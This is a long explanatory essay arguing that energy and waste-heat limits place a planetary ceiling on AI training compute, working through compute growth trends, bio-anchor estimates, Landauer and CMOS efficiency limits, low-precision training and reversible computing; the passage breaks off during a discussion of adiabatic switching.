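# Thermodynamic Limits on AI Training Compute and the Case for a Planetary Ceiling

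## Training compute, energy and the argument for a ceiling

The thermodynamic limits on AI training compute are the limits that energy and heat place on how much computation can go into training an AI model. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it kept growing at that pace for a few more decades, one training run would need more power than Earth receives from the Sun. This is the basis for the idea of a planetary ceiling, a maximum size for any training run on Earth, regardless of budget.

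### Operations, energy and power

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP here always means a number of operations, and speed is given in FLOP per second. To train a model, a developer runs a large body of data through it and keeps adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compiles many of the public figures on the subject. By the convention in its newsletter *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), training compute covers only the final run that produces the model. It excludes experiments and dead ends, although AI companies use many times as much compute on those as on final runs, according to Ostrovsky in *What you need to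 know about AI energy use*. It also excludes the computing that answers users' questions once the model is finished.

A recent frontier model takes around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. Ostrovsky calculates that if every person on Earth did one operation per second, the job would take about 400 million years. Numbers this large are easier to compare by their orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. An error of a factor of two would ruin most engineering estimates, but it changes the answer here by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

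Power is the rate at which energy is used. The joule measures energy, and a watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills count energy in kilowatt-hours, each equal to 3.6 million joules. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, used 310 gigawatt-hours. That much energy would last a little over four months at a steady 100 megawatts, or thirteen days at a gigawatt. The total heat is the same in both cases, but at a gigawatt it is released ten times as fast. A planet constantly sheds heat to space, so its temperature depends on how fast heat is released rather than on the total. A limit on waste heat is therefore a limit on power, and it caps a training run's compute only if the run's duration is also limited.

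One equation ties these quantities together:

**training compute (FLOP) = FLOP per joule × power (watts) × time (seconds)**

Multiplying power by time gives the energy in joules, and multiplying that energy by FLOP per joule gives the number of operations. This is true by definition for any computer. The calculation goes wrong only if power and efficiency are measured for different parts of the system, for example if the efficiency is that of a bare chip and the power is that of a whole building.

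Grok 4 is a good example because estimates exist for both its training energy and its training compute. Epoch AI started from 246 million chip-hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips in xAI's data center, which each draw up to 700 watts. It multiplied the resulting energy by 2.03 to include the other hardware around the chips, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training usually draw less than their maximum. The result is about 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10^15 joules. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing compute by energy gives 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule for the whole facility.

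A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows the largest training run drawing over 100 megawatts on average. With power rounded to 100 megawatts, multiplying efficiency, power and time (4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule × 10^8 watts × 1.1 × 10^7 seconds) comes back to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If only the chips' power is counted, without the switches, pumps and transformers, the efficiency is about 10^12 FLOP per joule, still some way below the 10^13 that the best current chips can reach at low precision. The compute and energy figures are both uncertain because they depend on xAI's public statements about the run, which Epoch AI acknowledges are often vague. But even a threefold error would be only about half an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the many orders of magnitude involved in the question of a ceiling.

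### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. This rate is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and has increased compute by a factor of roughly 10,000 over the period. Epoch AI finds that growth has been nearly as fast since 2010, at 4.4x a year, mostly because of higher spending.

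Training compute has grown because developers run more chips at once, train for longer, and use better chips. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips had risen 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Extra chips thus account for about two-fifths of the growth and longer runs for about a third.

These sources do not match the terms of the identity one for one, since a faster chip may also draw more power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has been doubling every year. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, and the length of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplying the three growth factors (2 × 1.4 × 1.4) gives about 3.9x a year, just below the lower end of the interval for compute growth. An exact match would be surprising, because the three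 estimates come from separate fits to different sets of models and years. Power is the largest of the three factors, so most of the growth has come from higher power and less from better energy efficiency.

The largest known run is still Grok 4's, a record well over a year old. A run that had kept pace with the trend since July 2025 would now be about ten times larger. Part of the gap may be due to secrecy, since Epoch AI can only count models for which it has enough public information to make an estimate, but part of it may be real. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company had found better returns in post-training, the later stage of training that had recently begun to produce "reasoning" models. Post-training had been a tiny share of the total, so OpenAI could scale it up many times on a smaller model and still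 use less compute overall. Epoch AI expected developers to return to the old trend once post-training itself took a lot of compute, "though perhaps not for long". The 5x figure is best read as the trend in the largest runs, with a good deal of variation around it, and it is not guaranteed to hold for the next twenty years.

### Why 10^25 and 10^40

The lower end of the range, 10^25 FLOP, is a legal and historical marker. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model at that scale, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 that have reached it since. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number as the threshold above which a model may pose "systemic risks" (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that the first model past 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

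Going from 10^25 to 10^40 means growing by 15 orders of magnitude. At 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, that takes between 21 and 22 years. The ends of the confidence interval give about 19 years at 6x and 25 years at 4x. Counting from Grok 4 instead leaves 13.3 orders of magnitude, which takes 19 years at 5x. From either starting point, the trend would reach 10^40 in the mid-2040s if it continued unchanged, so a limit that sounds remote can still matter for plans that span decades.

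No developer has announced a plan for a run of 10^40 FLOP. Figures of that size entered the discussion through Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, which she discussed on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021). Cotra wanted to estimate when AI powerful enough to transform the economy would arrive. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated compute as the key bottleneck and asked how much of it training such a system would take and when someone could afford it. To estimate the amount of compute, she used reference points from biology, which she called anchors. One is the computation a single human brain performs over a lifetime. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation of all the animal brains in the line of descent that produced humans. The reasoning is that evolution was a search that ended in human intelligence, and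 a developer with no better idea could in principle repeat it.

According to CeSIA, a French AI safety center, the estimate assumes that the average ancestor's nervous system did as much computing as that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such ancestors were alive at any time. Cotra's total for the whole population is 10^25 FLOP per second, which implies 10^4 FLOP per second per worm. Neurons have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds, or hundreds of millions of years. Multiplying the population's total by that time gives 10^41 FLOP.

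Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% and regarded it as an upper bound. In her model, the requirement shrinks as algorithms improve, from 10^41 in 2020 towards 10^36 by the end of the century. A true replay of evolution would need more compute, because it would have to simulate the environment as well as brains. A bound based on the calories that animals could have eaten is lower, at about 2 × 10^40.

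Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the forecast against the record and reports that Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. The models of 2026 can do days of skilled work on their own, and as far as anyone outside the labs knows, their training runs used some fourteen orders of magnitude less compute than the evolution anchor. So 10^40 is a poor guess at what powerful AI requires. It is still a useful upper reference point because it is roughly the most compute anyone has given a reason to use, so a ceiling well above it would hardly matter.

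### Why the standard run lasts a year

Since the identity contains time, a developer with limited power could in principle reach any total by waiting. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model to show why competition makes that a bad plan. Suppose a developer must finish by some deadline and can choose when to start. An earlier start gives more time to compute, but a later one gives better hardware for the same money. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of length *L* that ends at the deadline yields an amount proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), because each extra year of training means using hardware that is a year older. That amount peaks at *L* = 1/*g*, so a developer who trains for longer ends up with less compute than a rival who spends the same money but starts 1/*g* years before the deadline.

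The best length for a training run then depends on which growth rates *g* includes. With hardware progress alone, which Sevilla and colleagues put at 0.28 a year, it is 3.6 years. Adding 0.54 for better algorithms shortens it to 1.2 years, because a run keeps the methods it started with. Adding another 1.03 for growing budgets would cut it to six and a half months. That is too short for a developer who can add newly bought chips during a run, and so need not wait for a bigger budget before starting. With an allowance for this, the same model gives about ten months.

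A later update by Epoch AI leaves budgets out for that reason and uses newer growth rates of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware. These equal continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30, which sum to 1.40, so the estimated limit on run length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs are still shorter than this, but on the current trend they will reach the limit around May 2027. After that, longer runs will no longer be one of the three sources of growth in training compute.

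Assuming a one-year run therefore slightly favors the developer, and it matches the yearly averages that climate scientists already use for flows of sunlight and heat. The difference between nine months and twelve is about an eighth of an order of magnitude. The case for short runs assumes fast progress, however, and progress would presumably slow as chips and algorithms neared their own limits. If *g* fell to 0.1, the best length would be ten years. A run that long would raise the compute of a single run by one order of magnitude, which is useful but small compared with the fifteen at issue.

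### The argument in four premises

If training time is fixed at a year, total compute depends only on efficiency and power. The case for a planetary ceiling is that both are bounded.

1. Every operation costs at least some minimum of energy.
2. That energy ends as heat at the place where the computing happens.
3. Earth can supply only so much power, and can shed only so much extra heat at a tolerable temperature.
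4. Frontier training stays on Earth.

Therefore the training compute of a run of given length has a ceiling.

The first premise puts a maximum on FLOP per joule. "Some minimum" has to mean a fixed amount of energy above zero that no future technology can go below. If the energy per operation could keep halving forever, it would never reach zero, but a fixed supply of power could support an unlimited number of operations per second, and there would be no ceiling.

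The second premise connects computing to climate. In a modern data center, as Ostrovsky describes it, liquid coolant runs through metal plates against the hardware and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. This protects the chips but does not reduce the total heat, and the pumps and fans add more.

The third premise contains two limits, one on energy supply and one on waste heat, and either would be enough to bound power. The heat limit depends on what temperature is tolerable, which people have to decide because physics cannot. Any ceiling based on it therefore applies only to a stated amount of warming. The fourth premise is a prediction about where companies will choose to build. Without it, the other three would still limit what Earth can host, but we could conclude little from them about how far training compute can go.

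The ceiling is the highest possible FLOP per joule, times the most power Earth can supply or tolerate, times the number of seconds in a year. The growth trend doesn't affect the ceiling, only how soon it would start to matter.

At Grok 4's efficiency of 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, a one-year run of 10^40 FLOP would draw about 7 × 10^20 watts, or 700 million terawatts. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight strike Earth, so data centers would have to become 4,000 times more efficient for all of that sunlight to power the run.

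## How many operations a joule can pay for

Data centers can become 4,000 times more efficient only if the energy used per operation can fall by the same factor. According to the argument for a ceiling, this energy has a minimum. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for any machine that erases information, and the transistors in today's chips have a much higher one.

### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the thermodynamic minimum energy for erasing a bit in 1961. A bit of memory is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as a particle that can sit in a left dip, representing 0, or a right dip, representing 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left dip wherever it was before. Both starting states then lead to the same final state, so nobody can tell from the result where the particle started.

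Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states, it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit reduces W from two to one, so it lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

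A machine cannot avoid using this energy by checking the bit first and moving the particle only when it is in the right-hand dip. The check leaves a record of where the particle was, and the machine must erase that record before reusing the space. Most logic gates also lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

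The heat from erasing a single bit is so small that it took half a century for anyone to detect it. Antoine Bérut and colleagues, at the École normale supérieure de Lyon and two German universities, measured it in 2012. Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer confirmed the prediction more precisely in 2014, using a microscopic particle in a trap. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested something closer to real hardware, a magnetic memory bit. Flipping it took 4.2 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, about 44% more than the limit.

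Only an arbitrarily slow erasure reaches the limit exactly. Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that a faster erasure takes extra work, which doubles each time the duration halves. Some philosophers of physics, including John Norton, have objected that the usual derivations of Landauer's principle are circular, though Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda have since derived it from the second law. In theory a machine could also erase information by using up another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, instead of energy, but no working computer does.

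### From erasures to FLOP

At 300 kelvin, a joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. The number of FLOP this allows depends on how many bits each operation erases, which has to be estimated. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, assumes 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so 8 of the 16 input bits are lost. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and the note rounds the total to ten. At ten erasures per FLOP, a joule allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

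The only step in this calculation that is a law of physics is the kT ln 2 limit. The number format is a choice, and using 4-bit numbers would roughly double the result. The weakest step is allowing for so few erased bits from intermediate results. A standard 4-bit multiplier contains 28 gates and adders, most of which lose about a bit per operation, so one multiplication erases nearly 30 bits instead of 4. An 8-bit multiplier has about four times as many parts and would erase over 100 bits. A computer built from such multipliers would manage about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule at the Landauer limit. A circuit that kept its intermediate results and later undid them, as in reversible computing, could erase fewer than ten bits. So 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule is a reasonable round figure for a very well organized machine that still erases bits, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

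### The limit for today's kind of transistor

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient CMOS chips could become. CMOS, short for complementary metal-oxide semiconductor, is the transistor technology in practically all processors. Their definition covers digital chips that store bits as electric charge, separate memory from logic, and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It excludes analog chips, optical links and reversible logic. They count operations on 4-bit numbers, which take less energy than operations on longer numbers, because they want an optimistic bound.

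Ho and colleagues begin their calculation with the heat released when one transistor switches. They give the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2 (0.69). This error doesn't affect the result, because a transistor that must hold its state reliably needs ten to a hundred times more energy. Earlier estimates of this minimum energy run from 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules, and the paper uses a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18.

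Ho and colleagues next estimate the number of transistor switches per operation. They count 368 transistors in the 4-bit multiplier and trim this to 300 because engineers can usually simplify a whole circuit a little. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any one clock cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches. Real chips need far more. The Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of those serve that purpose, this is about ten times what a plain 16-bit multiplier would need. The extra transistors handle control and other number formats. Ho and colleagues therefore allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. Multiplying by the energy per switch and inverting gives 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, counting only the energy used by transistors.

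Every time a transistor switches, it also charges or drains a wire. Charging and draining a wire turns energy CV² into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. The capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed in fifteen years, and Ho and colleagues allow at most a tenfold improvement. Today's chips have about 240 nanometers of wire per transistor, five times the spacing between neighboring transistors. Ho and colleagues keep that ratio and assume the wire could shrink to between 190 and 12.5 nanometers per transistor, with the shorter length for transistors only a few atoms across. Voltage matters most because the energy depends on its square. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is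 off, and the resulting errors would cancel the savings. Ho and colleagues assume 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

Multiplying the extremes gives roughly 2 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule for the wires alone. (The paper's table has 1.3 × 10^18 at the top, but the text elsewhere uses 10^19, so the table probably contains a misprint.)

Transistors also leak current when they are off. If they leaked as much as older designs do, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would waste 520 watts. Newer transistor shapes cut this to about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the final sum. They note that it could matter again at very low voltages.

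Repeatedly drawing random values from all these ranges and combining the energy requirements gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. In the middle of the ranges, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy, so a breakthrough in only one of them would improve efficiency by at most a factor of about two.

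The CMOS limit is about 6,400 times lower than the Landauer limit. At the same midpoints, a switch uses 60 times kT ln 2, and an operation takes 300 switches, compared with ten erasures in the Landauer calculation. Wires then double the energy. These factors, none of which is a law of nature, explain most of the gap.

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule, and the CMOS limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14, which is 207 times higher. This limit relies on Ho and colleagues' assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because pencil-and-paper multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. A 16-bit operation therefore uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Comparing the H100's 16-bit figure with the 4-bit limit would overstate the possible improvement as 3,000-fold.

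### Where chips stand in 2026

Nvidia rates its newest AI chip, Rubin, at 35 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per second for training. It also advertises 50 × 10^15 for running finished models, but that figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the chip's maximum power at 2,300 watts and describes an 1,800-watt setting that Nvidia considers the most efficient. At 2,300 watts, Rubin's peak is 1.5 × 10^13 4-bit FLOP per joule. At 1,800 watts it would be 1.9 × 10^13 if the chip lost no speed, though it presumably loses some. Either way, the best chips now perform on the order of 10^13 4-bit FLOP per joule.

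| Number format | Rubin at 2,300 watts (FLOP per joule) | CMOS limit (FLOP per joule) | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310-fold |

These are peak figures for a bare chip, and a training run gets much less. Grok 4's training used 246 million H100-hours, which would have produced 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the chip's full 16-bit speed. The run took about 5 × 10^26, or 57% of that. The chips also drew only about three-quarters of their maximum power, so they reached 76% of their peak operations per joule. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of a server multiply a chip's power use by 1.53, equipment outside the servers by another 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by another 1.4. Together these make 2.44, nearly the same total as in the Grok 4 estimate. Dividing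 76% by 2.44 gives 31% of the chip's peak operations per joule.

Chips fall short of full speed partly because they wait for data, and moving data also takes energy. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about as much energy as 500 operations, so an efficient program has to use each number many times after fetching it. Even at peak speed, an H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, nearly five times the energy of the arithmetic alone.

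If a run on Rubin chips kept the same 31%, it would get about 5 × 10^12 4-bit FLOP per joule. Nvidia states that a 100-megawatt site can power 40,000 Rubin chips, which gives a higher figure, a peak of 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule across the whole facility. That allows only 2,500 watts per chip, including overheads. With the overheads Epoch AI assumes, even a chip set to 1,800 watts would need 4,400. The site would need much lower overheads than that, or the chips would have to run well below their rated power.

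With chips at the CMOS limit and the same losses as Grok 4's, a facility would reach about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. That is about 3,300 times Grok 4's efficiency, if 4-bit operations are counted as equal to the more precise ones used to train Grok 4. It is slightly short of the 4,000-fold gain needed for a run of 10^40 FLOP powered by all the sunlight that strikes Earth.

### How long the improvement can last

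The energy efficiency of computers doubled about every 1.6 years for most of the second half of the twentieth century, a trend known as Koomey's law. After 2000, the doubling time rose to about 2.6 years. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates a doubling time of two years, while Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated three.

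Rubin's 4-bit efficiency would have to double 8.3 times to reach the CMOS limit. This would take 17 years, until about 2043, if efficiency doubles every two years, and 25 years if it doubles every three. The uncertainty in the limit shifts the 2043 date by about five years in either direction.

The faster rate may already be out of date. In 2024 the best chip in Epoch AI's comparison was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule. Rubin reaches between 1.7 and 2.2 × 10^12, depending on the power setting, so there has been almost no gain at that precision in two years. Chu and colleagues attribute this to Nvidia's decision to double the width of the chip's arithmetic units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, because it believed most AI work would move to those formats. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from using shorter number formats, which can be shortened only a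 few times.

The chip industry's own roadmap, as Ho and colleagues report it, is also cautious. It projects that by 2037 transistor spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers, wire capacitance will not improve, and chips will run at 0.6 volts. At 300 wires per operation, those values would limit chips to about 2.4 × 10^14 4-bit FLOP per joule, 16 times better than Rubin, whereas growth of 40% a year would give a 40-fold gain by then. Designers could make up the difference by using fewer wires per operation, but the 2040s seem early for chips to reach the CMOS limit.

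### Shorter numbers

If halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, 2-bit arithmetic would raise the CMOS limit fourfold and 1-bit arithmetic sixteenfold. The gain at the Landauer limit would be smaller, because the erasures counted there grow only in proportion to the number of bits. Either gain would help training only if a model can still learn with numbers that coarse.

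Even 4-bit training is new. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes using 4-bit numbers to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and compares it with a copy trained using 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit model's prediction error stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The 4-bit model did slightly worse at coding but scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit model.

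The run was only partly 4-bit, however. Training broke down when the researchers used 4 bits for every large matrix multiplication, so they kept 16% of those layers at 16 bits. They also kept other sensitive parts at higher precision and the master copy of the parameters at 32 bits. On a Rubin chip, where 16-bit work runs at about a ninth of the 4-bit speed, leaving 16% of the multiplications at 16 bits would more than double the time they take. The researchers also suggest using 8 bits for those layers, which would add only about 16% to the all-4-bit time. Later work has compared several such recipes on medium-sized models, but *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) leaves open whether the results carry over to larger production runs.

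Reducing precision below 4 bits seems to bring no further benefit. *QuEST* (2025) tested training with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. Among models that used the same amount of memory, those trained with 4 bits performed best once the training run was long enough for the model's size. Using fewer bits per parameter fits more parameters into the same memory, but each one contributes less.

Large runs may even need numbers with more bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) derives that, for a limited compute budget, the most efficient precision rises with the amount of training data. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, found that the best precision also rises with the compute budget. In their tests, the best fully 4-bit recipe had an error 1.07% higher than 16-bit training. They argue that part of such a gap remains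 however large the model or the dataset.

They illustrate this with a single parameter whose ideal value is 1/4 but which the computer rounds to a whole number. The training program stores the unrounded value but computes each correction from the rounded one. When the unrounded value is just below 1/2, it rounds to 0, which is too low, so the correction raises the unrounded value. When it is just above 1/2, it rounds to 1, which is too high, so the correction lowers it again. The rounded value therefore flips between 0 and 1 forever instead of settling on 0, which is closer to 1/4.

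Their largest model had only 0.9 billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier runs is a long extrapolation. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) also gives a theoretical counterexample, using a simplified model of training in which the computer rounds up or down at random, so that the errors tend to cancel. There, low precision need not set a minimum error, as long as model size and training length keep growing.

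Going below 4 bits would raise the CMOS limit by little more than a factor of ten at best, and much of that gain would be illusory because each operation would accomplish less. If the largest training runs need 8 bits, the limit drops to 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule.

### Colder chips

Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings cannot reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 3 kelvin could erase a bit with a hundredth of the energy it needs at 300, but a refrigerator must then do work to move the heat to the warmer surroundings. A perfect refrigerator that removes heat Q from a chip at temperature T_c and releases it into surroundings at T_h uses work equal to Q × (T_h − T_c)/T_c. Adding Q itself, the total heat released is Q × T_h/T_c. With Q at its minimum of kT_c ln 2, the chip's temperature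 cancels out and the total is kT_h ln 2. The minimum therefore depends on the temperature of the surroundings, which is about 300 kelvin on Earth. A real refrigerator needs more work than a perfect one, so cooling the chip below that temperature raises the total.

Ordinary chips have slightly more to gain from cooling because they are so far above the Landauer limit. The lowest voltage at which a transistor can switch falls with temperature, and energy use falls with the square of the voltage. If a chip at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, could run at about a quarter of its usual voltage, it would use about a fifteenth of the energy. But a refrigerator a quarter as efficient as a perfect one would bring the total to about 13 times what the chip itself used, eliminating nearly all of the saving. Better refrigeration might preserve a twofold or threefold saving, but cooling on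 Earth cannot bring any chip's total energy use below the Landauer limit.

### The least energy that training needs

All these limits concern the energy needed per operation, but a developer's goal is a trained model. Recent work examines the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for learning itself.

*The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) examines fitting a line to data, about the simplest kind of learning. It calculates the minimum heat released as the temperature times the entropy that the computation removes, which depends only on the inputs and outputs and not on the steps between them. By the same logic, a language model's training run need not erase more information than went into it. Fifteen trillion tokens at about 17 bits each contain 2.6 × 10^14 bits, and erasing all of them at 300 kelvin would release less than a millionth of a joule. Training Grok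 4 used 10^15 joules. Real machines cannot get close to such a bound, because it assumes a perfectly reversible physical process from start to finish.

Tkachenko's *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) considers an analog network that might come closer. Elastic couplings take the place of multiplications. An input pulls on one end, and the structure relaxes into its only stable shape for that input, which gives the answer. Landauer's limit applies to memory with two or more long-lived states, so it does not apply to this machine. If the input changes slowly enough, getting an answer takes no energy. At the highest useful speed, it takes about kT for each dimension of the network's widest layer, however many parameters the network has.

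Learning is different, because the parameters themselves have to change. Thermal noise constantly jostles them, and what the network has learned stands out only if training has lowered the system's energy by more than the noise can blur. Tkachenko finds that this takes at least a few kT per parameter, however slowly the training goes. For a model with 671 billion parameters it comes to several billionths of a joule for the entire run. Running at full speed costs much more:

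| Training a model with 671 billion parameters | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| Current hardware | 10^-1 |
| Digital computer at the Landauer limit, 16-bit | 10^-8 |
| Ideal analog network at full speed | 10^-14 |
| Ideal analog network, arbitrarily slow | 10^-22 |

The digital row is based on each operation discarding 16 bits, counted in essentially the same way that gave ten erasures for 8-bit numbers. At full speed, the analog network is six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, so the Landauer limit on FLOP is not a limit on learning itself.

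This is a very weak basis for forecasting hardware. Tkachenko tested the theory on a simulated network with 1,510 parameters that read handwritten digits. The energy needed there grew in inverse proportion to the remaining errors, so an accurate network needs far more energy than the minimum. The theory does not cover attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another. It also leaves out storing the parameters after training, as well as control, measurement and data conversion, which use most of the energy in real devices. A company can copy a trained digital model almost for free, but it would have to train every analog network separately.

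Analog machines of this kind could weaken the first premise, but nobody has trained anything like a frontier model on one. Digital computers need memory with stable states, so they can get below the Landauer limit only by erasing fewer bits.

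## Whether reversible computing removes the limit

Landauer's minimum applies to erasing bits, so it would not apply to a computer that erased nothing. Forethought concedes that such a machine could exceed its figure of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. This is the most serious objection to the first premise, which requires a fixed minimum energy per operation.

Landauer thought reversible computing was a dead end because a machine that never erased anything would have to keep a record of every step, and the records would soon fill its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this in 1973. The machine runs the calculation forward and keeps its records, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns every record to its blank state and leaves only the input and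 the answer.

### A small example

The Toffoli gate takes in three bits and puts out three. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1, and otherwise changes nothing. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so the gate loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

Suppose a program must check whether three bits, x, y and z, are all 1. An ordinary chip needs two AND gates. A reversible one needs three Toffoli gates and two extra bits that start at 0, one for scratch work and one for the result:

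| Step | x | y | z | Scratch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate 1: flip scratch if x and y are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate 2: flip result if scratch and z are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate 3: repeat gate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gate 3 resets the scratch bit to 0 without erasure, because x and y are still there and determine its value. Resetting the bit without using x and y would have erased it. Checking *n* bits this way takes *n* − 2 scratch bits and 2*n* − 3 gates instead of *n* − 1.

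Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps, which is bearable, but the memory it needs is a bigger problem because it grows with the length of the calculation. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save most of that memory by taking more time. Suppose a program splits a long calculation into 1,024 segments and saves its state after each. It can clear a saved state only by recomputing it from an earlier one. If it clears them all at the end, the whole calculation takes 2,047 segment runs and room for 1,024 saved states. If it instead works in 32 blocks of 32 segments and clears up after each block, it never holds more than 63 saved states, but it needs 3,969 segment runs, nearly four times the original 1,024.

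### Why slow circuits lose less energy

Reversible logic alone saves almost no energy. As *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out, a computation can be logically reversible and still dissipate energy. Toffoli gates made from ordinary transistors would get as hot as any other gates, because ordinary chips switch abruptly, which turns half of the energy CV² (capacitance times voltage squared) into heat when a wire charges and the other half when it drains, whatever the wire's resistance.

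Adiabatic switching avoids most of this by raising the supply voltage gradually. Moving a charge CV in time T takes a current of CV/T. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so over the whole ramp the heat is

**(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²**

Raising the voltage gradually, over 20 times the circuit's natural response time RC, loses a twentieth of CV² as heat, which is a tenth of the loss from abrupt charging. Each further doubling of the ramp time halves the heat. Lowering the voltage just as gradually sends the charge back to the supply for reuse.

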